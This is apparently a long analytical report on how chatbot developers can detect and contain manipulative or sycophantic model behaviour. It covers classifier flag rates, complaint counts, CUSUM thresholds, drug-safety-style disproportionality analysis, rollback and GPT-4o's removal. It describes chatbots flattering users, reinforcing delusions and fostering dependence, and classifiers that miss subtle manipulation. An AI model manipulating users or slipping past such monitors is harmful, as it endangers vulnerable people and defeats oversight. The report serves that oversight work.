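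Incident reports describe what happened after a conversation, which chat logs don't show. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a Wall Street Journal count that linked a mass shooting, a murder-suicide and at least seven suicides to long ChatGPT sessions in 2025. At least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o. Some of the cases involved other companies' models. Sharma and colleagues also cite a 2025 article by the clinician Østergaard in *JMIR Mental Health* on delusions that emerge from conversations with chatbots.

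Such reports cannot show how common these cases are, because the number reported depends on which families contact a lawyer or a journalist, and editors favour the most dramatic. As Digital Trends points out, a link between chatbot use and a crisis does not prove that the chatbot caused it. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and some of them would have suffered a crisis without it. The number of such coincidences grows with the number of users. A doctor may see the patient's condition clearly but have no transcript and not know which model version was involved.

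Incident reports are also slow. A crisis may take weeks to develop and a lawsuit months to prepare, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o by the time the newspaper published its count. Still, incident reports are the signal most likely to reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to measure. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not searching conversations for psychological distress, so they had no flag rate that would have shown an increase. One well-documented case can justify a new classifier, and staff can then search recent traffic for similar conversations.

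### Tests by outside researchers

An outside test counts failures over a known number of prompts or accounts. Researchers can repeat it on each new version, and the result does not depend on whether users notice harm. For example, Digital Trends reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less prone to fostering unhealthy dependence or backing up beliefs that might be delusional.

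A disagreement over the teen version of ChatGPT shows the weak point of this approach. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, set up more than a dozen test accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The Indian Express reports that alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

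The dispute is about how closely a test account resembles a real one. If alerts depend on a long history, tests on a new account will understate how well established users are protected. But they may accurately show the protection given to a teenager who signs up during a crisis. Testing a dozen accounts can show that a failure occurs, but not how often.

Developers' own tests have a similar limitation. OpenAI built its test sets for mental health and emotional reliance from cases that its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so a score of 97 per cent does not mean that 3 per cent of real replies fail. The scores are useful for comparing two versions under the same conditions, and rollback decisions often depend on that comparison.

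### Follow-up surveys

Transcripts don't record what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked, and proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance. Sharma and colleagues also recommend user interviews, along with randomised trials. They cite two trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological wellbeing. These results are a reason for caution about high ratings given in the moment, but a lack of benefit is not evidence of manipulation.

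Asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them would have the same problem as relying on complaints. It would be better for an interviewer to ask, without mentioning manipulation, what the person now believes and check it against the facts, or ask what they spent and whether they would spend it again. Comparing users of the new version with a random group still on the old one would show whether false beliefs or regretted decisions had become more common.

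At the rate found on Claude.ai, a random survey covering 10,000 conversations would include only about eight with severe reality distortion potential, even if everyone answered. To reach more of them, a developer would have to over-sample flagged conversations, and so would learn little about the cases its classifier had missed. People in the worst condition may also be the least likely to reply. Answers take weeks to collect, so they would come too late for containment, but they could still inform the decision to end it.

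### What developers are unable to see

Privacy limits every signal that depends on the content of conversations. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that automatically classifies conversations and summarizes them in groups for researchers, so that nobody reads an individual's chat without permission. The summaries did not always match the transcripts. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic checked the automated labels by hand only on conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug.

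Limits on who can read conversations affect the confirmation step in a decision rule. Under the example rule for a chat assistant, two reviewers read a random sample of 200 flagged conversations. A company that lets people read only the conversations users share could not do this. It would have to sample from users who had pressed a feedback button, which over-represents strong reactions, or get consent in advance from a random panel of users. Retention limits also make it harder to establish a baseline. Anthropic's figures for 2024 and 2025 come only from rated conversations because it keeps ordinary ones for a limited period. A developer who expects to need a baseline should save the weekly counts before deleting the text.

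Gradual manipulation is especially hard to detect. The Claude study treated each conversation separately, and Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. A chatbot might encourage a user's distrust of his family a little each evening for a month without any one conversation crossing a threshold. To detect this, the developer would have to link one person's conversations over time, which is more intrusive than checking each one separately.

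A developer loses most of these signals when it openly releases a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Those conversations do not pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has no flag rate, ratings or record of session length, and it does not know how many users there are. A duty to collect these signals would not give the developer the missing data. Users who want to complain may know only the name of the app.

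For signs of manipulation, the developer of an open model relies on outside testing, incident reports and whatever the businesses that host the model choose to share. If the developer also runs its own chatbot on the same weights, that traffic can give an early warning, but it may not show how other copies behave, because people may have retrained them or given them different instructions. A safety case for an open model therefore cannot simply reuse the monitoring claim from a hosted model's safety case.

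The table below compares the signals for a hosted chatbot. The speeds are rough judgements, since developers seldom publish how long their monitoring takes.

| Signal | Speed | Coverage | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag rate | Hours to days | All conversations the developer may process, or a random sample | False alarms and missed cases; shifts in what users discuss |
| User reports and complaints | Hours for obvious faults; weeks or never for successful manipulation | People who notice harm and report it | Can fall as manipulation becomes more effective |
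| Thumbs ratings | Minutes to days | Users who choose to rate | Can rise with flattery and false belief |
| Usage patterns | Hours to days | Nearly all users, without reading content | Cannot distinguish useful, absorbing and manipulative conversations |
| Incident reports | Weeks to years | A few severe cases, including events outside the chat | No rate, uncertain cause, selective publicity |
| Outside tests | Days to months after a release | Chosen prompts and test accounts | May not resemble real use |
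| Follow-up surveys | Weeks to months | People who agree to answer | Too few severe cases; victims may still be unaware |

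## How should the threshold be set?

When manipulation is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. A threshold on the raw flag count can therefore miss a serious rise in manipulation, or be crossed when the model has not changed.

### What a rise in flags can mean

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 0.05 per cent, or 5,000, are manipulative. Its classifier catches 80 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the rest (its false-positive rate). The table shows a normal day, a day when manipulation has doubled, and a day when an update to the classifier has raised the false-positive rate to 0.24 per cent.

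| | Normal day | Manipulation doubles | Classifier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| False flags | 19,990 | 19,980 | 23,988 |
| All flags | 23,990 | 27,980 | 27,988 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 17% | 29% | 14% |

When manipulation doubles, flags rise by only 17 per cent because the number of false alarms does not change. The classifier update produces almost exactly the same rise with no change in the model. Random variation would move a count of this size by only a few hundred, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either rise. The developer can be sure that something changed, but cannot tell from the total whether it was the model or the classifier.

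Reviewers can tell whether manipulation has doubled or the classifier has started flagging conversations more readily by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. In a sample of 200, they would find about 57 manipulative conversations in the first case and about 29 in the second. Chance would rarely shift either figure by more than 13.

The example also shows that a threshold that sounds cautious may be very lax, since manipulation would have to quadruple for flags to rise by half. The invented rule for a chat assistant given earlier has the same weakness. It triggers only when the flag rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent. Because only about 15 per cent of its flags are correct in an ordinary week, manipulation could increase fourfold without triggering it.

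### Correcting the flag rate

The flag rate is the sum of two parts: the true rate times the sensitivity, and the harmless share times the false-positive rate. Rearranging that sum gives the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form and notes that it assumes a classifier better than random guessing. On the normal day it gives (0.2399 − 0.2) / (80 − 0.2), which is 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent, and after manipulation doubles it gives 0.10 per cent. After the classifier update, it also gives 0.10 per cent if staff still use the old false-positive rate, but the correct 0.05 per cent if they use the new one. A developer should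 measure the error rates again whenever the classifier changes, and run the old and new classifiers side by side until the new one has a baseline.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a calibration set of examples that people have labelled. This set must be very large when the behaviour is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar points in different peer reviews. Its calibration set had 94 dissimilar pairs, and the classifier wrongly marked three as similar. That is enough to estimate a rate of around 3 per cent, but if the rate were 0.2 per cent, 94 harmless conversations would most likely contain no false flags. To estimate that rate to within 0.02 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 200,000 harmless conversations, and an error of 0.02 points would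 still change the estimate of manipulation by half its normal value.

Labelling a sample of flagged conversations requires far fewer labels. The true rate also equals the flag rate times the share of flags that are correct, divided by the sensitivity, so this method doesn't need the false-positive rate. With 200 labelled flags, the estimate for the normal day would usually fall between 0.034 and 0.066 per cent, which is more precise than the other method's estimate with 200,000 labels.

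Both versions depend on the sensitivity, which is the hardest number to measure. The hypothetical classifier misses 1,000 manipulative conversations a day among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so reviewers reading unflagged conversations at random would find about one missed case in every 10,000. Staff can instead test the classifier on known examples planted in the traffic, but these may be easier to detect than real ones.

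*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions, and estimated that the checker recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one test the checker reported no defects, so the formula had nothing to scale up. If such a checker reports defects in 10 per cent of cases, the paper calculates that the true rate could be 29 to 56 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because the paper measured recall by type of defect, not by individual reply. A low flag rate from a weak classifier is therefore no evidence of safety. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity is barely higher than the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

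The correction also assumes that error rates measured on one set of cases hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calls its own assumption of this kind plausible but untested. The assumption is open to doubt for manipulation because a new model may manipulate more subtly than the examples used for calibration. If manipulation doubled in the invented chatbot while the classifier's sensitivity halved to 40 per cent, the classifier would flag 23,980 conversations a day, ten fewer than normal.

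### A daily limit and a running total

Complaint counts are small enough for chance to matter. Suppose a chatbot normally receives 100 reports of manipulation a day. If users report independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of 100, or 10, so the count falls between 80 and 120 on most days.

The simplest rule is a daily limit, such as an alarm on any day with more than 130 reports. If nothing has changed, the alarm would go off by chance about once every 586 days. But if an update permanently raises the average to 110, the alarm would take about 36 days on average to go off, and more than 80 days in one case out of ten. The delay is long because the rule uses only one day's count at a time, and 110 is well below 130.

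A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward from one day to the next:

S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x is the day's number of reports, k is a reference value slightly above the baseline, and h is the alarm limit. S starts at zero, grows on days when reports exceed k, shrinks on days when they are below k, and never drops below zero. The next table shows ten invented days after the average has risen to 110, with k at 105 (five above the baseline) and h at 50.

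| Day | Reports (x) | x − 105 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 96 | −9 | 0 |
| 3 | 115 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 104 | −1 | 9 |
| 5 | 121 | 16 | 25 |
| 6 | 103 | −2 | 23 |
| 7 | 118 | 13 | 36 |
| 8 | 109 | 4 | 40 |
| 9 | 112 | 7 | 47 |
| 10 | 111 | 6 | 53 (alarm) |

No single day came near 130. Ten days is also what theory predicts. The statistical software company SAS publishes tables of how long a CUSUM takes to go off, measured in standard deviations, and these give the following figures for a one-sided chart with k at 105:

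| h | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect a rise to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 60 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

With h at 50, the CUSUM is more than three times as fast as the daily limit and gives fewer false alarms. Raising h to 60 delays detection by two days and nearly triples the time between false alarms.

The SAS tables assume that daily counts follow a bell curve. Real counts have a longer upper tail, so false alarms come more often than the tables predict. For a matching design with a baseline of four reports a day, the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an interval between false alarms of 421.6 days, not 931. The effect is smaller at 100 reports a day, where a standard approximation puts the interval at roughly 800 days.

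A CUSUM detects a large jump more slowly than a daily limit does. For a jump of five standard deviations, here to 150 reports a day, the chapter gives a detection time of 1.69 days for a CUSUM and 1.02 days for a conventional single-day limit. Quality engineers often run both, according to the chapter. In this example, the two rules together would produce roughly one false alarm a year.

The chapter also describes restarting S at half of h instead of at zero after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. In the chapter's example, this cuts the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.35, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. A developer could do the same when a corrected model goes live.

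*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes software for monitoring hospitals, gives two common ways to choose the threshold, h. One is to fix the average time between false alarms, for example at five years. The other is to cap the probability of a false alarm within a set period. Either way, the developer has to decide how many false alarms its reviewers can investigate properly and record that number with the threshold.

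### Why real false-alarm rates are higher

The intervals above hold only if the baseline is right. A baseline of 100 reports a day, estimated from two weeks of data, would have an error of about 2.7 reports a day. If staff set the baseline at 100 when the true average is 102.5, the interval between false alarms falls from 931 days to 142, according to the SAS tables. Daily counts may also vary more than they would if people reported independently, because people copy one another's complaints or post the same conversation. If the standard deviation were 15 instead of 10, the same CUSUM would give a false alarm about every ten weeks.

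Predictable cycles can also cause false alarms. Suppose the average of 100 reports a day comes from 92 on each weekday and 120 on each weekend day, when people have more time for personal conversations. An ordinary weekend adds 30 to S, and the following weekdays bring it back down. A four-day holiday weekend adds 60 and sets off the alarm. Comparing each day's count with the number expected for that kind of day solves this problem. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes how England's hospital mortality monitoring does something similar for individual patients. It adds up the differences between each patient's outcome and the risk of death predicted from that patient's characteristics. A developer could likewise predict the chance of a flag from a conversation's topic, product and day of the week, so that a surge of relationship questions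 would not register as a change in the model.

Some patterns are too irregular to model in this way. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) covers data in which each value depends on earlier ones. The method builds simulated series from randomly drawn blocks of consecutive past observations, which preserves the dependence, and adjusts the limit until false alarms in those series are as rare as intended. A developer with a year of stored daily counts could do the same, as long as that year didn't include an undetected episode of manipulation.

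Repeated checking also adds false alarms. If an analyst tests every day whether reports are above normal, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent days is 79 per cent. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, the average interval between false alarms is at least one divided by the daily false-alarm rate, which here guarantees only 20 days. The CUSUM intervals already account for daily checks, but they no longer apply if someone checks every hour, or tries several time windows and reports the most alarming result.

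The same thing happens within a conversation when a classifier scores it after every exchange. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe conversation crosses the threshold at any point, so a longer conversation has more chances to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one exchange in 10,000. The false-positive rate would be 0.2 per cent for conversations of 20 exchanges and 0.24 per cent for conversations of 24. If users talked for longer, flags would therefore show the same misleading rise as after the classifier update in the first example.

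For a test with a definite start, such as the rollout of a new version, analysts can use "anytime-valid" statistical methods, which let them check the results as often as they like. These methods work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The analyst starts with £1 and may bet only at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the analyst checks, so reaching £20 is good evidence of a change. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tested such monitors on 148 simulated cases in which the monitored model was still accurate, with 300 runs of each, and the share of false alarms stayed below the chosen limit in every case. The tests did not involve chatbots, but the guarantee is mathematical, so it also applies to them if the baseline is correct. A CUSUM,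 by contrast, will eventually give a false alarm, and the developer can choose only how long that takes on average.

### What happened when hospitals used these alarms

Imperial College London has run CUSUM charts on deaths in English hospitals since 2007, covering 122 types of diagnosis and procedure. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the alarm limit gives each chart a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm over 12 months. That is strict for a single chart, but about 135 hospital trusts (the bodies that run the hospitals) could have more than 16,000 charts between them, which would produce about 16 false alarms a year. The system generated 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, about 90 a year, so most of them probably reflected more than chance.

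A change in recorded deaths can still have an innocent explanation. Cecil and colleagues examined 204 alerts, of which the national regulator pursued 154. The hospitals found care that could be improved in 69 per cent of the pursued cases and problems with how staff had coded the data in 50 per cent. In 25 per cent, they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. The study had no comparison group, and a review of patients' notes at a hospital with no alert might also have found something to improve, so the 69 per cent figure overstates how well the alerts identified bad care.

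The data problems resemble the classifier example, where a change in measurement looked like a change in the model. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborn babies' health scores, advises checking the accuracy of the data first. For a chatbot, this means confirming that the classifier, the complaint form and the definition of a conversation have not changed since staff measured the baseline.

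The hospital system also took a median of 15 weeks to send the hospital a letter after the limit was crossed, which is far more time than a developer would save by choosing a better statistical method.

### Reports driven by news coverage

In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked reports of adverse reactions before and after the media covered complaints about it in 2018. These reports averaged 6 a month before any coverage, 25.5 during newspaper coverage and 79 during four months of television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

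MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm experience it, or blame ordinary symptoms on the drug. Their data can't rule out that some patients already had genuine problems and learned from television that they could report them. France had a larger surge in 2017 after a change in the inactive ingredients of the thyroid drug Levothyrox. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* says that patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, most of them linked to the new formula, and that researchers who looked for a pharmacological explanation found none.

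Developers should not ignore complaints just because they follow publicity, since too little publicity can hide a real problem. When the formula of another thyroid drug changed in Israel in 2011, doctors saw patients with hormonal problems but did not connect these with the drug because they didn't know about the change, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. Chatbot users may also fail to connect problems with an update that was not announced.

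A sensible rule lets any surge of complaints trigger the confirmation step, and then relies on evidence that news coverage affects less. If the share of correct flags in random traffic has not changed, publicity is the more likely explanation for the surge. Staff can also check when the conversations took place. A cluster of complaints about conversations from before the first news story, all with the same model version, deserves more weight than a cluster about conversations that users started to check the story.

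### What drug safety can contribute

Medicines regulators have long worked with reports that arrive without any reliable count of how many people took the drug. Their standard tool is disproportionality analysis, which asks whether an adverse event makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all others. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual measures. They start from four counts, shown here with invented complaints about a chatbot:

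| | Complaints of manipulation | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| Earlier versions | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

The proportional reporting ratio is a/(a+b) divided by c/(c+d). In the invented figures, manipulation accounts for 4 per cent of complaints about the new version and 1 per cent of those about earlier versions, so the ratio is 4. The reporting odds ratio, (a/c)/(b/d), is similar, at 4.1. One common threshold requires a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from those expected by chance) of at least 4. The figures easily meet all three conditions.

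The method suits a chatbot whose number of users changes quickly. If the new version gained twice as many users and twice as many complaints of every kind, the ratio would stay at 4. Cutroneo and colleagues cite an appraisal of signals found by the US Food and Drug Administration that judged the method effective for detecting risks of new drugs early. They caution that the ratio compares shares of reports and does not measure risk. A ratio of 4 therefore doesn't mean that the new version manipulates four times as often. They add that media coverage of a particular harm inflates the ratio, and that testing many combinations of drug and event produces false signals, a problem most of the 92 studies in one review had not dealt with adequately. They conclude that specialists have to read the individual reports before anyone infers a cause.

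Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If an outage prompted 3,000 extra complaints about the new version, manipulation would fall to 1 per cent of its complaints and the ratio would fall to 1, even though the number of manipulation complaints had not changed. The choice of comparison group can hide a signal too. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug, methylphenidate, made up 51.3 per cent of the comparison pool and could have masked signals for the others, so the study repeated its analysis with different comparison groups. If a developer's earlier version was notorious for flattery, the developer would need to leave it out of the comparison group, or a new version almost as bad would look normal. For this sort of reason, Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a signal as proof of safety.

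### Small groups that an average conceals

Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations on the invented chatbot involve a user in a mental health crisis, and an update makes manipulation ten times as common in those conversations alone. Total flags rise by only 1.5 per cent, from 23,990 to about 24,350 a day, which no reasonable threshold would detect. Flags in crisis conversations rise from 240 to about 600 a day, so a separate threshold for those conversations would detect the change at once.

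*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studies monitors that read the internal activity of AI agents. It chooses the threshold that detects the most bad cases while keeping false alarms within a fixed limit, and notes that false alarms may stay within that limit on average but exceed it for a particular group. A developer can set a limit for each group instead, but the paper doesn't claim to meet such limits because several of its groups had too few examples to calibrate a threshold.

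Separate thresholds also multiply false alarms. Fifty CUSUMs that each give one false alarm every 931 days would together give one about every 19 days. Raising h from five standard deviations to six would lengthen that to 51 days. The developer should therefore choose a short list of groups in advance, based on who would suffer most from manipulation, such as teenagers and people discussing suicide, delusions or medical treatment. Choosing groups by topic means staff don't need to know anything about the user beyond the conversation.

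### Single cases that should trigger action

Some cases are serious enough to review individually. Drug regulators keep lists of designated medical events, which Cutroneo and colleagues describe as rare, serious reactions that a drug is very likely to have caused. One example is torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Reviewers can examine such reports without waiting for a ratio to cross a threshold. Rates alone are not enough. The hospital system, for example, does not send alerts when the expected number of deaths is below five.

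A developer could draw up a similar list for manipulation. It might include cases where the model talks a suicidal user out of seeking help, assures a user with delusions that relatives are plotting against them, or makes false claims to persuade someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. The list should describe what a transcript can show the model did, and not only what happened to the user. Some users of a popular chatbot will come to harm for unrelated reasons, and these cases would keep setting off a trigger based on outcomes alone. Staff should still have to look for the transcript when there is a credible report of a death.

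When a case on the list arrives, a named person should read the conversation within hours, and staff should test whether the current version repeats the behaviour and search recent traffic for similar conversations. Whether to restrict or withdraw the model at that point depends on the downsides of each action. Staff should take only weak reassurance from failing to reproduce the behaviour. If they send the same prompts 200 times and the model behaves well every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. If 10,000 users a week bring that situation to the chatbot, a rate of 1.5 per cent would mean 150 failures a week.

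## Which action should follow a confirmed signal?

After confirming a signal, a developer can choose from seven main actions, listed here from lightest to heaviest. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback took about 24 hours. The other speeds are rough judgements that assume the developer had already built the controls.

| Action | Speed | What it fixes | What it breaks | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
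| System-prompt patch | Hours | Tone and other obvious habits | Some harmless replies become stiff or evasive | Restore the old prompt |
| Stricter output filter | Hours to days | Replies that the classifier recognises | Legitimate replies that look similar | Loosen the filter |
| Switching off a feature such as memory | Hours | Manipulation that depends on the feature | Personalisation and long-running projects | Switch it on again, if the data still exist |
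| Restricting access by age, account or product | Hours to days | Exposure of the people most at risk | Service for anyone wrongly included | Lift the restriction |
| Rollback | About a day | Faults that the update introduced | The update's improvements | Release a corrected version in stages |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | The tendency to manipulate, if training succeeds | Other behaviour, in ways that need fresh tests | Return to the weights from before |
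| Withdrawal | Hours, or months with notice | All exposure through the developer's own service | Work and attachments built on the model | Restore access, if the weights and servers remain |

A system-prompt patch reaches only the products whose prompt the developer writes, and businesses that use the model through an API usually write their own. A patch can also make the model look repaired when it isn't. If the prompt forbids flattery, the flag rate may fall even though the training that produced the flattery has not changed, and the flattery may return in long conversations or on topics the prompt doesn't mention. Staff should test the model without the patch before they close the investigation.

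Filters block many harmless replies when manipulation is rare. A filter that blocked everything the earlier example's classifier flagged would interrupt five harmless conversations for each manipulative one. A filter limited to a few dangerous subjects, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, would interrupt far fewer people.

Switching off memory makes sense if the model uses stored personal details to make its flattery more convincing, as OpenAI found in some cases in April 2025. Staff should block the model's access to the memories rather than delete them, because deletion is permanent and investigators may need the records.

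Restricting access by age requires a way to tell who is young. OpenAI had rolled out age prediction for users under 18 in most markets by January 2026, so it could probably restrict a feature for likely minors quickly. Age prediction will miss some teenagers and misclassify some adults, and an age limit doesn't protect vulnerable adults. A developer can instead move only sensitive conversations to a safer model, if it can recognise them in time.

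Retraining can remove the tendency to manipulate while keeping the update's improvements, which rollback cannot do. But it is too slow to protect anyone in the first week, so it normally follows a quicker action.

### When an action is worth its cost

An invented example shows how to choose. Suppose that an update, if harmful, will do 100 units of further harm before the next scheduled release replaces it. A patch costs 2 units, because some replies get worse, and averts 40 units of harm. Rollback costs 15, in lost improvements and disruption, and averts 95. If p is the probability that the update is harmful, the expected losses are:

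- no action: 100p
- patch: 2 + 60p
- rollback: 15 + 5p

The patch is better than doing nothing when 40p is greater than 2, which means the probability p is above 5 per cent. Rollback is better than the patch when 55p is greater than 13, which means p is above about 24 per cent.

| Probability that the update is harmful | No action | Patch | Rollback | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 15.2 | No action |
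| 10% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 15.5 | Patch |
| 30% | 30.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 | Rollback |
| 60% | 60.0 | 38.0 | 18.0 | Rollback |

Counting alarms gives the same 5 per cent threshold. If one alarm in 20 is real, patching after every alarm causes 40 units of loss in total and prevents 40, so the developer breaks even. A developer that waits for proof before doing anything gives up the patch's benefit whenever the probability that an alarm is real is between 5 per cent and near certainty.

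Staff should therefore apply less disruptive containment, such as a patch, before the confirmation step and decide whether to roll back after it. Suppose the probability that an update is harmful is 15 per cent after the first alarm. Staff apply the patch at once, and reviewers spend a few hours reading conversations. If the review confirms 90 per cent of harmful updates and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of harmless ones, a confirmation raises the probability to 61 per cent, and staff roll back. A negative result lowers it to 2 per cent, and staff remove the patch.

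The thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. If the harm were 200 units and each action averted the same share of it, the threshold above which rollback beats the patch would be about 12 per cent. If the older version had much of the same fault, as it did in April 2025, and rollback averted only 60 of the original 100 units, the threshold would be 65 per cent.

Adding these units together also requires a judgement about whose losses count. Users bear most of the harm, while the developer loses revenue and engineers' time. If the developer counted harm to users at a tenth of its real size, the patch would be justified only above 50 per cent, and rollback would never be justified. The people who set the values should therefore include someone who is not responsible for the product's growth.

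### What rollback needs

To roll back, a developer needs the earlier weights, system prompt, filters and settings, and enough servers to run the old version for everyone. Before restoring that version, the developer should check it with the same test that exposed the fault.

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm done before a rollback. In the earlier chat assistant example, the bad update added 800 manipulative conversations a day. Over the 42 hours that the example rule allowed, that is 1,400 extra manipulative conversations if everyone has the update and 70 if only 5 per cent of users have it. The smaller group produces fewer flags, so staff may need longer to notice the rise, but they can compare the group with users who still have the old version.

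The old version must also work with everything that has changed around it. If engineers have altered how the model calls a search tool or a calendar, the old version may send requests in a format that the tool no longer accepts. Stored memories can also preserve the bad update's false claims. If the update told a user that his family was plotting against him and saved this as a fact about his life, the old version will read that note after the rollback and may treat it as true. It also inherits unfinished conversations that contain the bad version's replies. Developers can prepare by labelling each memory with the version that wrote it, so that staff can set aside the suspect ones.

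Experiments on simulated robots suggest that such leftovers matter. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, studied robots whose skills came in replaceable modules. They checked four things about each new module:

- whether existing software could still operate it
- whether existing rules still constrained it
- whether it behaved differently
- whether recovery procedures still worked

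A module that passed ran first in a sandbox and then in "shadow" alongside the live version, without controlling the robot.

With these checks, the robots completed 67.4 per cent of their tasks and no unsafe module went live. Without them, the robots completed 72.9 per cent, but by the sixth round of upgrades 60 per cent of activations were unsafe. Rollback succeeded in 79.8 per cent of the cases in which a module's behaviour drifted after activation, so about one in five failed even in a system designed for rollback. That rate doesn't carry over to chatbots, which have no physical movements to interrupt, but it is still a good reason to rehearse a rollback before relying on one in a safety case.

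Shadow running is possible for a chatbot too. The new version writes replies to real messages, and staff classify those replies, which users never see. This can catch a single manipulative reply but not manipulation that develops over many exchanges, because users are responding to what the old version wrote.

### Where rollback cannot reach

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot roll the model back. It can publish a corrected version, remove the original from its own site and ask hosting companies to switch. None of this changes the copies on other people's computers, and the people who hold them may never hear of the correction. The safety case for an open model therefore has to rely more on what happens before release. For example, the developer could first run the model for some weeks as a hosted service, where rollback still works.

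Rolling back a developer's chatbot does not change the model used by business customers who have pinned their software to a dated version. They pin it so that its behaviour stays the same when the developer updates the chatbot. Pinning protects them from a bad update but also delays a correction, because customers pinned to a faulty version keep it until they switch or the developer shuts it down. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. That exception lets OpenAI act quickly, but the customer's product may stop working as a result.

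Some customers also fine-tune a model on their own examples. According to OpenAI, these fine-tuned versions shut down when the base model does, so a customer cannot keep its own additions and discard only the fault. The customer has to start again from another model.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users got no notice period and that one aim of the launch was to remove a confusing menu of models. OpenAI did not present the removal as a safety measure, although days earlier it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

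Users protested immediately, and on 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could select it. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. GPT-5 remained the default, although *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how different GPT models respond to users, says that OpenAI restored GPT-4o as the default for paying users.

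OpenAI then restricted GPT-4o without removing it. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that on 2 September the company announced a router that could send sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 27 September, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice, which few of those attached to the model would consider long enough. The company's reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It again did not mention safety. A 0.1 per cent share is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Free users could not choose the model, so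 its share among those who could was probably higher.

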